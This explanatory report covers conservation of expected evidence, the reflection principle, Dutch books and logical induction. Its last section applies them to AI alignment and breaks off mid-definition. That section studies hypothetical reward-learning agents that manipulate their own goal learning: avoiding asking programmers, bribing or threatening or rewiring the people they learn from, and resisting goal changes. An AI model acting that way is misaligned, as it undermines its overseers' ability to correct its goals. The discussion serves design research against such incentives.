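# Conservation of expected evidence and its uses in arguments about AI alignment

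## What does conservation of expected evidence say?

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory about agents that reason by the rules of probability. The probability such an agent now gives a claim equals the average of the probabilities it might give the claim after an observation, weighted by how likely each is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and human reasoning, gave the theorem this name in 2007. It has since been used in two ways in writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Stuart Armstrong used it to derive conditions on machines that learn their own goals, and others have cited it in disputes over how worried about AI one should expect to become.

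Yudkowsky's example in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) comes from Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 anonymously published an attack on the courts that tried them. The extract *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting* follows the trial of a woman Spee calls Gaia. The court treats an evil life as strong evidence against her, and a good life as equally strong evidence, because witches take care to seem virtuous. It takes fear in prison as a sign of a bad conscience, and a lack of fear as the boldness witches are known for. It presumes that people who flee on hearing they have been denounced are guilty, and that the devil is holding those who stay in place. Even a successful defence counts against Gaia, because the court reasons that only a witch would be so eloquent.

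Judges see only one half of each dilemma, so they might accept any one of these inferences, but Spee, as a confessor, saw both halves. The two halves cannot both be right, because if fear makes guilt more probable, the lack of fear must, by arithmetic, make it less probable.

### The derivation

H stands for the claim at issue, and E for something the agent might observe. A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim at a given time. The prior, P(H), is the agent's credence in H before it observes whether E occurs. The posterior is its credence in H afterwards, which is P(H|E), "the probability of H given E", if E occurs and P(H|not E) if it does not. By definition, P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E), the share of E's probability on which H also holds. The expectation of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

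H can hold together with E or without E, and there is no third way for it to hold:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The definition of conditional probability, rearranged, turns P(H and E) into P(H|E) × P(E), and does the same for not E:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The right side is the sum of the two posteriors, each multiplied by the probability of ending up with it. This sum is the expected posterior, and it equals the prior, which completes the proof. If an observation has more than two possible outcomes, the sum has one term for each, provided that exactly one of them must occur.

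The mathematics was already known before 2007. The last line is the textbook law of total probability, which the wiki entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, also calls the law of iterated expectations. Yudkowsky added the new name and the lesson that one can seek evidence to test a theory, but cannot honestly expect any plan for gathering evidence to raise one's confidence in it on average. This lesson requires an assumption that the algebra does not. P(H|E) is a probability the agent holds now, and it predicts the agent's later credence only if the agent will in fact adopt it on seeing E. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which ties present credence to expected later credence, is one attempt to specify when an agent must do so.

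The rest of this report uses the following example. A device has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, and a test sounds an alarm for 60% of faulty devices and 5% of fault-free ones. Of 1,000 devices, 100 are faulty and 900 are not, so the alarm sounds for 60 faulty devices and 45 fault-free ones. The alarm therefore has a probability of 10.5%, and it raises the credence in a fault to 60/105, or about 57%. Silence has a probability of 89.5% and lowers the credence to 40/895, or about 4.5%. In the average weighted by these probabilities, the alarm contributes about 6 percentage points (10.5% of 57%) and silence contributes about 4 (89.5% of 4.5%), which add up to the agent's original credence of 10%.

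The changes, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore cancel. An alarm would add about 47 points with a probability of 10.5%, and silence would subtract about 5.5 points with a probability of 89.5%. Multiplying each change by its probability gives 4.95 points in both cases. This is why Yudkowsky writes that every expectation of evidence comes with "an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence".

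### What silence is worth

Since the prior is a weighted average of the two posteriors, it lies between them. If an alarm would raise the credence, silence has to lower it. Yudkowsky, in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), put this against the proverb that denies it. The proverb is not foolish, though, because the effect can be tiny. What matters most is how likely the evidence was to appear if the claim were true. Compare the test above with two poorer ones, each of which detects only 6% of faults:

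| Faulty devices that set off the alarm | Sound devices that set off the alarm | Credence after an alarm | Credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 6% | 5% | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| 6% | 0% | 100% | 9.5% |

In the last row, an alarm is conclusive, but the agent learns almost nothing from silence. Yudkowsky's example is the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that a gap is very weak evidence against a species having existed, even if a find would have been conclusive. The exact rule uses odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. Silence multiplies these odds by the probability of silence given a fault divided by the probability of silence given no fault. This ratio is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, for the good test and 0.94/0.95, or 0.99, for the test in the middle row.

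The same post has a modern counterpart to Spee's judges in Earl Warren, a California politician. In February 1942 he told a congressional hearing that the lack of any sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", since it suggested that a hidden Fifth Column was biding its time. Yudkowsky answers that a Fifth Column might well hold back, but that the absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no Fifth Column. In a comment under the post, a reader partly defends Warren by distinguishing disorganised saboteurs from disciplined ones. For illustration, suppose the prior is 50% for no saboteurs, 40% for disorganised ones and 10% for disciplined ones, and that the chances of a winter without sabotage are 100%, 20% and 90% in those three cases. After such a winter, the probability of disciplined saboteurs rises from 10% to about 13%, while the probability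 of saboteurs of any kind falls from 50% to about 25%. The absence of sabotage can therefore be evidence for one particular kind of plot. But Warren would then have had to take an act of sabotage as evidence against that plot, and it is hard to believe that he would have.

### Direction and size

*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Abram Demski, 2019) shows that a common summary of the theorem, "you cannot predict which way you will update", is false in general. The agent with the device is 89.5% sure that its credence in a fault is about to fall. This does not justify lowering the credence in advance, because the likely small fall is balanced by an unlikely large rise. Demski's example is a universal law that one mostly believes. Each observation that fails to refute the law raises the credence a little, and a counterexample would reduce it to zero, so one can be at least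 as sure that the credence will rise as one is of the law itself. The summary is exactly right only in symmetric cases, such as when the credence is 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

Forecasts with a deadline show the same lopsidedness day after day. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, discusses questions of the form "will this happen by that date?", where the event could come at any time. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within ten days, spread evenly, the right forecast is about 9.0% after one day without it and about 8.1% after two. The forecast keeps falling unless the event occurs, when it jumps to 100%. The effect can also occur without a deadline. In Lewis's other example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election and expects the next piece of news to favour him because he is the favourite.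 Good news would move the forecast to 63% and bad news would move it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the expected forecast is still 60%, so a long run of small upward steps does not prove that the forecaster was slow to update.

Demski's other correction is that the alternative to observing E in the equation is failing to observe E, which need not mean observing E's negation. Suppose the tester also has a green lamp that lights for 10% of faulty devices and 55% of sound ones, and that in the remaining cases neither the lamp nor the alarm goes off. The green lamp lowers the credence in a fault to about 2%, and the absence of any signal lowers it to about 7.7%. A weighted average that includes only the alarm and the green lamp comes to 7% instead of 10%, because it omits the 3 points contributed by devices that produce no signal.

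A test can therefore be good even if it can never return a negative verdict. Demski writes that a yes "only requires the possibility of silence". When he stops to check whether he is dreaming, he concludes with confidence that he is awake. The check almost never returns the answer "dreaming", because in dreams he does not get as far as running it, so completing it is evidence that he is awake. He is only moderately confident of this claim about dreams, but certain of the mathematical point. A cleaner example comes from logic. If the axioms of set theory yielded a proof of their own inconsistency, that would be decisive, even though consistent axioms cannot yield a proof of their own consistency.

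How evidence reaches the agent is also part of the observation. An advocate who presents only favourable facts will find some whether or not the claim is true. Demski used to ignore such advocates unless they offered a mathematical proof, but now thinks this discarded information. It is better to estimate how strong a case the advocate could be expected to make, then become more confident in the claim if the actual case is stronger and less confident if it is weaker.

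### How far a credence can climb

Conservation of expected evidence limits the probability of a large rise in credence. Let p be the prior, and let a be the probability that the posterior is at least k times p. Those outcomes contribute at least a × kp to the average posterior, which equals p by the theorem. The other outcomes can't contribute less than zero, because probabilities are never negative. So a × kp is at most p, and a is at most 1/k. This is Markov's inequality, a standard result about nonnegative quantities, applied to a credence. A credence has at most a one in two chance of at least doubling and at most a one in five chance of growing at least fivefold.

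No test of the device can therefore have more than a 20% chance of raising the credence from 10% to 50% or higher. The test in the example has a 10.5% chance. The same limit applies to losing confidence. An agent that is 99% sure of a claim gives its denial a credence of 1%, so it can assign at most a 2% probability to the next observation lowering its confidence in the claim to 50%.

Running a hundred tests instead of one does not raise the limit on the agent's chance of crossing 50%. The agent's successive credences form a martingale, a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything known so far, is the present value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a martingale which never goes below zero has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value, however long it runs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this version of the bound to worry about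 AI.

Ramdas and Manole prove Ville's inequality in three lines in *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023). The idea is to record the credence until it first reaches 50%, then keep the record fixed at its current value. The record is still a martingale, because it moves with the credence until that moment and stays constant afterwards. Its expected value on any later date is therefore still 10%. The record is at least 50% on that date exactly when the credence has reached 50% by then, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most 20%. This bound holds however late the date is.

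Unlimited attempts don't raise the maximum chance of reaching 50%, because the worst case is a single all-or-nothing attempt, as Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025) point out in *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*. A credence that starts at 10% either jumps to exactly 50%, with a probability of 20%, or drops to zero and stays there. Any other sequence of updates divides the same 20% among several attempts. In the example, the alarm has a 10.5% chance of sounding and taking the credence past 50%. After silence, the credence is 4.5%, and its chance of ever reaching 50% is at most about 8.9%. Multiplied by the 89.5% chance of silence, that adds 8 points, for a total of 18.5%. The remaining 1.5 points are lost because the alarm raises the credence to 57% rather than exactly 50%.

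### If the claim is true

All these limits hold under the agent's own probabilities, before it knows the truth. If the device is faulty, the alarm sounds with a probability of 60%, so the credence passes 50% with three times the probability given by the bound of 20%. The average posterior given a fault is 60% of 57% plus 40% of 4.5%, or about 36%, up from a prior of 10%. Given no fault, it is 5% of 57% plus 95% of 4.5%, or about 7%. The agent does not know which average applies, so it weights the first by 10% and the second by 90%, which gives the prior of 10%.

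If H is true, its probability is expected to rise whatever numbers are chosen. Let p be the prior probability of H and q the posterior after some outcome. By Bayes' theorem, that outcome is q/p times as probable if H is true as it is overall. The average of q if H is true is therefore the overall average of q² divided by p. The overall average of q is p, and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the result is at least p. It exceeds p whenever the observation carries any information about H. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, asked a substantial number of economists and statisticians whether they knew this fact. None did, though none was surprised. Francetich and Kreps traced it to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing.

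A single observation can be more likely to move an agent's credence away from the truth than towards it, even though the average posterior moves towards it. In Francetich and Kreps's own example, Alice gives a 10% probability to her die being loaded so that it shows five one time in five instead of one in six. If the die is loaded, a single throw still has an 80% chance of showing another number, which lowers her credence to 9.6%, and her average posterior rises only to 10.06%.

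This also resolves an old puzzle of the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why an agent should collect data if it expects its credence in every hypothesis to stay the same. Good's answer was that decisions made with more information are never worse on average. *The principle of predicted improvement* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an answer that doesn't involve decisions, which is that the agent should expect to put more probability on whichever hypothesis is true, even though it doesn't know which one that is. With the device, the expected credence in the truth rises from 82% before the test (10% of 10% plus 90% of 90%) to about 87% after it.

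Two people with different priors can each obey the theorem and still expect the other's estimate to move toward their own. *Information Validates the Prior*, in the journal *American Economic Review: Insights*, proves a general form of this result, in which, under certain conditions, one person expects better evidence to bring another's estimate closer to their own. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a fault at 50%, while a colleague puts it at 10% and agrees about how reliable the test is. The engineer calculates that the alarm has a 32.5% chance of sounding and that the colleague's credence will rise on average to about 22%. The colleague expects it to stay at 10% on average.

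## When must an agent expect its later beliefs to match its present ones?

The identity describes an agent's actual later credences only if the agent will adopt the posteriors it now calculates. Suppose the agent with the device knows that an alarm will frighten it into a credence of 80%, instead of the 57% its probabilities support. Its expected later credence in a fault is then 10.5% of 80% plus 89.5% of 4.5%, or about 12.4%, while its present credence is 10%. Its present probabilities still satisfy the theorem.

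Applying the identity to an agent's actual later credences requires further assumptions about the agent. It must be sure that it will conditionalize, meaning that its new credence in H will be its old credence in H given what it learned. It must also be sure that it will forget nothing. Finally, it must have a list of alternatives, exactly one of which is true, and be sure that it will learn which one and nothing more. Its possible later credences are then the posteriors in the identity, so they average out to its present credence.

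### The reflection principle

Van Fraassen, a philosopher, proposed the reflection principle in 1984. With P₀ for an agent's credences now and P₁ for its credences at a later time, it requires, for any claim A and any number r:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

An agent that obeys the reflection principle treats its later self the way a sensible person treats a good weather forecaster. That person's credence in rain, given that the forecaster will put the chance of rain at 60%, is 60%.

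Reflection implies the identity for the agent's actual later credences. By the law of total probability, P₀(A) is the sum, over all r, of P₀(P₁(A) = r) × P₀(A | P₁(A) = r). Under Reflection, the last factor equals r, so the sum weights each possible later credence by its probability. P₀(A) therefore equals the expected later credence.

An agent can satisfy the identity and still violate reflection. Suppose an agent has 50% credence in a claim and expects evidence that will justify moving to either 60% or 40%, with equal probability. It also knows that it will overreact and move to 90% or 10% instead. Its expected later credence is still 50%, so the identity holds. But its present credence in the claim, conditional on ending up at 90%, is only 60%, far below the 90% that reflection requires. An observer who checked only whether the agent's credences drifted up or down on average would find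 nothing wrong.

### A bet against one's later self

The usual argument for obeying either rule uses a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets offered at different times, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee it a loss. The argument assumes that an agent with a credence of 60% in a claim will buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true.

Suppose an agent has P(E) = 0.5 and P(H|E) = 0.6, but would raise its probability for H to 0.8 on learning E. A bookmaker who knows this makes two trades today. The bookmaker buys from the agent, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if H is true, and the sale is cancelled if E does not occur. The bookmaker also sells the agent, for 0.10, a ticket that pays 0.20 if E occurs. If E occurs, the bookmaker sells the first ticket back to the agent for 0.80, the agent's new price.

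| Bookmaker's gain from | E occurs | E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the ticket on H | −0.60 | 0 |
| Selling it back | +0.80 | 0 |
| Selling the ticket on E | +0.10 − 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The agent considers each trade fair at the time, but it loses 0.10 whether or not E occurs and whether or not H is true. The bookmaker makes 0.20 on H only if E occurs, and the ticket on E spreads that profit evenly over both outcomes. Briggs (2009) shows in *Distorted Reflection* that the sure gain is always the probability of E multiplied by the gap between the later credence and the conditional one, here 0.5 × 0.2. If the agent's later credence were going to be too low instead of too high, the bookmaker would take the other side of each trade.

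This is an argument for conditionalization. Van Fraassen turned it into an argument for reflection by replacing E with "my later credence in H will be r" and keeping the bets otherwise the same.

### Drugs, dinners and Shangri-La

The second argument seems to prove too much. In 1991, David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If someone is certain they will have taken it by tomorrow, reflection requires them to be 99% sure today that they can fly. That is plainly wrong, yet a bookmaker could profit from a person who refuses, using a ticket that pays 1 if the person can fly. The bookmaker could buy the ticket from them today for next to nothing and sell it back tomorrow for 0.99.

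William Talbott's case, also from 1991, involves ordinary forgetting rather than a drug. A diner eating spaghetti knows that she will one day forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one evening in ten. Her later credence that she ate it tonight will be 10%, but she can be nearly certain now because the plate is in front of her.

In a case Frank Arntzenius described in 2003, a fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. Anyone who comes by sea has those memories replaced on arrival with memories of the mountains. A traveller on the mountain path is certain that she is on it. But she expects that once she arrives, she will be only 50% sure that she came by the mountains, because she would have the same memories either way. She will lose her confidence even though nobody will have tampered with her mind, merely because she knows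 that somebody would have if the coin had landed the other way.

The cases break different assumptions. The drug spoils the agent's judgement, while in the other two the later self has less to go on. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, repairs the principle for lost information. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance without knowing that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding. The same goes for a later self. Writing P′ for its credences and X for whatever the agent knows now and will have lost by then, the amended rule is:

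P₀(H | later credences are P′) = P′(H | X)

If the diner's later self were told what the diner now sees on her plate, she would be sure about the spaghetti. Cases in which an agent loses track of time require a further repair. Someone waiting without a watch is 50% confident that a train will come, and sure that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. After fifty-five minutes, she can't rule out that the hour has already passed, and her credence may have fallen to 40%. She can foresee this, but it gives her no reason to lower her credence now. Elga's repair is to match her present credence to the one she would have then if she knew that exactly fifty-five minutes had passed.

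Wolfgang Schwarz denies that the traveller to Shangri-La should lose any confidence that she went by the mountains. In a 2008 talk, *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, he compares two robots that collect tennis balls. One keeps the recorded position of a basket until it meets contrary evidence, and the other wipes its record whenever the basket is out of view. The first does the job better. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, adds a Dutch book. A man has a perfect duplicate of himself built, including his memories. On Monday he pays 0.90 for a ticket that pays 1 if he once went to school. By Saturday, if he follows only his current evidence, he no longer knows whether he is the original or the copy, so he sells the ticket for 0.60 and loses 0.30. On this view a rational traveller stays certain that she went by the mountains and expects to stay certain,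 so Shangri-La is no counterexample to reflection. Her evidence on arrival does not support that belief, however. Schwarz accepts this consequence, but many philosophers would not, and his argument does not affect the drug example.

### Self-doubt and incoherence

Briggs gives a rule that covers the drug as well. Reflection, in its qualified form, binds an agent only if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. Given that certainty, and some idealizations such as perfect knowledge of its own present credences, the principle follows from the probability axioms. Other agents should correct for the error they expect:

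P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the average amount by which a later credence of r would exceed what the evidence supports. In one example, you are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed, and you know that he is eloquent enough to convince you completely. If he reports heads, your credence in heads will go to 100%. It should go to 95%, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the 10% chance that he is guessing, so D is 5 points. For the agent frightened by alarms, D is about 23 points. The corrected formula holds for any probabilities and puts the problem in a usable form, but the agent still has to work out D.

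If only some agents must satisfy reflection, something must be wrong with the Dutch book argument for it. Christensen argued that no diachronic Dutch book reveals a fault, since a clash between today's beliefs and tomorrow's is like a disagreement between two people. Briggs objects that nobody could reason or plan without relying on their own earlier conclusions, and instead distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. A person who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because the two beliefs cannot both be true, whereas a person who believes that she believes both is self-doubting and may just be mistaken about herself. In the same way, an agent whose policy is to move to 0.8 when its own conditional credence is 0.6 is incoherent, but one that merely suspects it will do so is self-doubting. Both lose money to the bookmaker, but only the first has a fault that it could remove by reasoning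 better now.

Rescorla supports the same division in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2023). The betting argument for reflection assumes that agents cannot be wrong about their own credences. Without that assumption, an agent that conditionalizes faces no sure loss for violating reflection, but an agent that follows any other updating rule still faces one. Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects that Briggs's test for distinguishing self-doubt from incoherence counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. Van Fraassen (1995) no longer relied on the betting argument when he defended reflection against critics who cited Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would ruin his judgement.

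A harder case is an agent that does not know its own credences. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe a woman who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, and will stay at 50% if it lands tails. Her expected later credence in heads is therefore 75%, although her present credence is 50%. Ordinarily she would notice that she was still unsure and infer tails, so the mismatch persists only if she cannot tell that she is unsure. A bookmaker who must fix every bet in advance cannot exploit her, but one who can respond to the prices she posts or the bets she turns down can, unless she also learns from those prices and refusals. Philosophers also dispute whether agents that are unsure what their evidence is can expect biased updates. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that they can, using the example of a wall that is almost certainly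 red and made of sandalwood, where looking and smelling would strengthen that belief whether or not it is true.

### Pushing a mathematician around

We have assumed so far that the agent sees all the logical consequences of what it knows. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that obeyed it fully could learn nothing from a proof. Real reasoners have logical uncertainty, which means they are unsure of claims that follow from what they know because they have not worked them out.

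Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how to manipulate a program that takes an obvious approach, assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and conditionalizing on each theorem as somebody proves it. Anyone who chooses which proofs the program receives can drive its credence in an undecided statement A as low or as high as they like, without giving it anything false.

The trick needs a theorem B that the program has not yet recognised as a theorem and to which it assigns a low probability if A is true. Suppose its credence in A is 50% and its credence in B given A is 40%. It then assigns 20% to A and B being true, 30% to A being true and B false, and 50% to A being false. Since B is a theorem, so is "A implies B", and the manipulator proves that to the program. The proof rules out the case where A is true and B is false, so the credence in A falls to 20/70, or about 29%.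 A second such theorem lowers it to about 14%, and a third to about 6%. To raise the credence again, the manipulator uses theorems to which the program assigns a low probability if A is false.

There are always more suitable theorems. If, given A, the program assigned every theorem a probability above one half and every refutable statement a probability below one half, we could use its probabilities to tell theorems from refutable statements with a procedure that always returns an answer. Mathematicians have proved that no such procedure exists. Demski compares the effect to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, the result that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. The paradox follows from the axiom of choice and may make people doubt the axiom.

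The program obeys conservation of expected evidence throughout. Before the first proof, it gives "A implies B" a probability of 70%. Learning that this statement is true would lower its probability for A to 29%, and learning that the statement is false would raise that probability to 100%, since the statement can be false only if A is true. The program's expected posterior for A is therefore 70% of 29% plus 30% of 100%, which is its prior of 50%. But the statement could never have turned out to be false, and the manipulator knew that. The theorem guarantees only that the program cannot predict a net change from its own probabilities, so someone who has done more mathematics can still predict one easily.

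The program ignores how the theorems it sees were selected, like a juror who forgets that an advocate chooses which facts to present. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that models where the theorems come from. The reasoner assumes that nature announces true sentences one at a time, drawing each from a fixed probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability, and discarding any draw that contradicts the earlier ones by the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". When the reasoner sees a proof of S, it conditions on nature having announced S next, not only on S.

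While A is still open, the next announcement is A itself with probability at least μ(A), so the credence in A can't fall below μ(A). By the same reasoning, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not A). If μ gives A and its negation 1% each, the credence stays between 1% and 99% whichever proofs are chosen. The credences also converge, and their limits depend on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order.

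The construction rules out a credence that swings between the extremes for ever, but readers of the cartoon version, *an untrollable mathematician illustrated*, pointed out that a manipulator can still move it within the permitted range. For nearly all sentences, that range is almost everything from 0 to 1, because the probabilities in μ must add up to 1 and so only finitely many sentences can have a μ above any given threshold. The reasoner also never detects the manipulation, because it expects the next proof to be an ordinary draw from μ however slanted the earlier ones have been.

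### Trust in the long run

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a more ambitious theory. It treats a reasoner's credence in a statement φ on day n as the market price that day of a share that pays 1 if φ is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out makes unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner can be computed.

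The theory has its own version of conservation of expected evidence, the theorem of no expected net update. Take any list of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a fast program can write out, and a rule f that picks, for each day n, a later day f(n). Write Pₙ for the credences on day n and Eₙ for the expectations the reasoner has on that day. The theorem then states:

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)] → 0 as n grows

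Roughly, if a share in φ kept costing 0.50 while the reasoner expected it to cost 0.60 later, a trader could buy the share and also sell, for 0.60, a promise to pay the share's later price. The trader would later sell the share, use the money to fulfill the promise, and keep a profit of 0.10. Repeating this trade often enough would yield unlimited profits.

A second theorem, called self-trust, is the counterpart of reflection. Conditional on the reasoner's credence in φₙ being above p on the later day, its present credence in φₙ is at least p, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero. The exact statement replaces the sharp cut-off at p with a narrow ramp, because a reasoner that knew its own credences exactly would run into paradoxes of self-reference.

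Both results are asymptotic. They don't limit how far the reasoner's expectations may stray from its credences on any particular day, and a logical inductor may behave foolishly for a very long time before it converges. They also concern the reasoner only as a mathematical object. A logical inductor comes to trust the later outputs of its own algorithm, but not whatever its computer will display tomorrow, because a hardware fault might corrupt the calculation, just as Christensen's drug corrupts a person's beliefs.

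Logical inductors resist manipulation by selected proofs, but they do not conditionalize. Their prices can change without any new observation, just because they have thought for longer. In 2020 Demski offered a general account of such reasoners, building on the "radical probabilism" of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. As *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains, Jeffrey rejected the view that a change of belief is justified only when it comes from learning something with certainty. For example, an agent might half-hear the device's alarm in a noisy workshop and become 70% sure that it sounded. If the agent's conditional credences stay the same, its credence in a fault becomes 70% of 57% plus 30% of 4.5%, or about 41%. Jeffrey also allowed the conditional credences to change.

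Demski drops the requirement that every update be a conditionalization on some statement the agent had already considered, but he keeps the laws of probability at each moment and conservation of expected evidence. A variant of the Dutch book above shows how an agent can satisfy conservation of expected evidence without conditionalizing. The bookmaker profited by knowing that E would move the agent from 0.6 to 0.8. Suppose instead that the agent will think further after learning E, and may end up at 0.8 or at 0.4 with equal chances. It does not conditionalize in either case, but its later credence still averages 0.6, and a bookmaker who cannot foresee the outcome of its thinking cannot make a sure profit.

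Demski's account also has stronger long-run requirements than ordinary conditionalization. Credences must eventually settle and be calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims to which the agent gives 70% credence turn out true. The account keeps reflection in a restricted form, in which the agent defers to its later credences when they come from a reasoning process it regards as sound. Demski concedes that this restriction is his interpretation and does not follow from the axioms, and he leaves largely open what makes a process sound.

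## Can an AI that learns its goals be kept from steering what it learns?

An agent that obeys conservation of expected evidence cannot expect any test it runs to push its own credence in a chosen direction. With the device, it would gain nothing from shifting its credence, because becoming convinced that a device is sound does not repair it. But an agent that is learning what to want could gain, because if it becomes convinced that its task is something easy, doing the easy thing counts as success by its own standards.

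A reward function is a rule that scores a whole history of actions and observations, and that an agent tries to maximise. When people write one by hand, the agent often earns a high score through behaviour they never intended, so researchers have turned to systems that learn the reward function from human answers or choices. Such a system needs some goals from the start, since without any it would have no reason to act or to learn. Its present goals can then influence which goals it acquires, which Armstrong (2015) calls "motivated value selection" in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. An agent could bribe or threaten the people it learns from. More subtly, it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or pick the wording that gets the answer it prefers.

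### Cake or death

In Armstrong's example, an agent is 50% sure it ought to bake cakes and 50% sure it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth one unit if baking is the right goal, and each death is worth one unit if killing is, so while the agent is unsure, it values each cake and each death at half a unit. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which goal is right, and it will believe their answer.

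A simple design error is to let the agent judge its later actions by its present goals. Suppose it thinks the two answers are equally likely. If it asks, it will either bake one cake or cause three deaths, worth 0.5 and 1.5 by its present goals, for an average of 1. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. The correction is to score each outcome by the goals the agent will have when it acts. The cake is then worth 1 and the deaths 3, so the agent asks, because asking is worth 2 on average and not asking is still worth 1.5.

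This correction stops working once the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts that the programmers would say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1 unit. If it does not ask, it stays undecided, and causing three deaths has an expected value of 1.5 units. It therefore avoids asking and kills three people. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, the incentive would reverse, because asking would be worth 3 units and not asking 1.5. The agent would then sacrifice up to 1.5 units to get somebody to say "cake".

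An agent that knew what it was going to believe about a fact would, under the reflection principle, believe it already. This agent knows what its goals would become and keeps its old ones. Armstrong therefore proposed a matching rule for goals. Write P(C(u)) for the agent's credence that u is the correct reward function (he calls it a utility function). For every u and every action a, the rule is:

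E[P(C(u)) after a] = P(C(u))

He called this rule conservation of expected ethics. It allows large changes of mind. If both answers are equally likely, asking moves the agent's credence in cake from 50% to either 0% or 100%, but the expected credence stays at 50%. If the agent knows the answer will be "cake", asking moves the expected credence from 50% to 100%, which breaks the rule.

The rule resembles conservation of expected evidence but does not follow from it, because the theorem applies to each action separately. The agent's expected credence after asking must equal its credence conditional on asking, which is 100% here. Likewise, its expected credence after not asking must equal its credence conditional on not asking, which is 50%. Probability theory does not require these two figures to be equal. For the device, the corresponding figures are equal because running a test does not cause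 faults. With goals, the designers have let "correct" depend on what happens after the agent acts, so they have to make it independent of the agent's choice of action themselves.

### When the average stays put

Armstrong showed in the same paper that his rule is too weak. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right goal. It can make either three of one or one of the other, and it will find out which is easier to make before it has to choose. If it stays undecided about its goal, it will make three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source would tell it that the harder one is the right goal. The agent would then make one of those, for a value of 1, so it avoids the source. This satisfies the rule because cake and death are equally likely to be the harder one, so the expected credence in cake is 50% whether or not the agent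 listens.

*Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) describes an agent that learns its goals from people's answers. The agent could build a robot that predicts what people are about to say and rewires their brains so that they say the opposite. If the agent thought the two answers equally likely before building the robot, it still does afterward, so expected ethics is conserved. The same is true if the robot rewires people at random.

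The 2015 paper has a stronger rule, which must hold given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h) after a] = P(C(u) | h)

Let h be "cake is the hard option". Given h, listening to the source would make the agent certain of cake, so the rule requires the agent to be certain of cake given h before it listens. It then expects 1 unit whether it listens or not, and has no reason to avoid listening. The rule also excludes the rewiring robot. Given that people are about to answer "cake", an ordinary question would make the agent certain of cake and the robot would make it certain of death, and its present credence cannot equal both.

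Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that obeys the stronger rule, and suspected that designers would have to restrict the facts the rule covers. His more practical proposal compensates the agent when people change its goals. If they replace u with v, the agent receives a constant equal to the score it would have expected under u minus the score it now expects under v. An agent that expected 3 units from deaths and now expects 1 from cake gets 2 extra, so its expected total stays at 3. It has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. But it also has no reason to learn what its goals should be, and it would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

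Armstrong had described this method earlier in a blog post, *Proper value learning through indifference*. In the comments, a reader asks why goals need special treatment. The reader argues that if there is a true utility function, tampering with the evidence only destroys information about it, and no sensible learner would do that. Another commenter replies that this works only if the AI cannot affect whatever its designers have defined as the true function. An AI might well affect the things that are easy to define, such as the contents of an input field that the programmers control.

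### Banker or doctor

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, make this distinction exact. They define a reward-learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of the agent's complete history h. An environment, μ, fixes how likely each observation is after each action. The process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities P(R | μ), which depend on the environment alone, such that for every reward function R and every history h:

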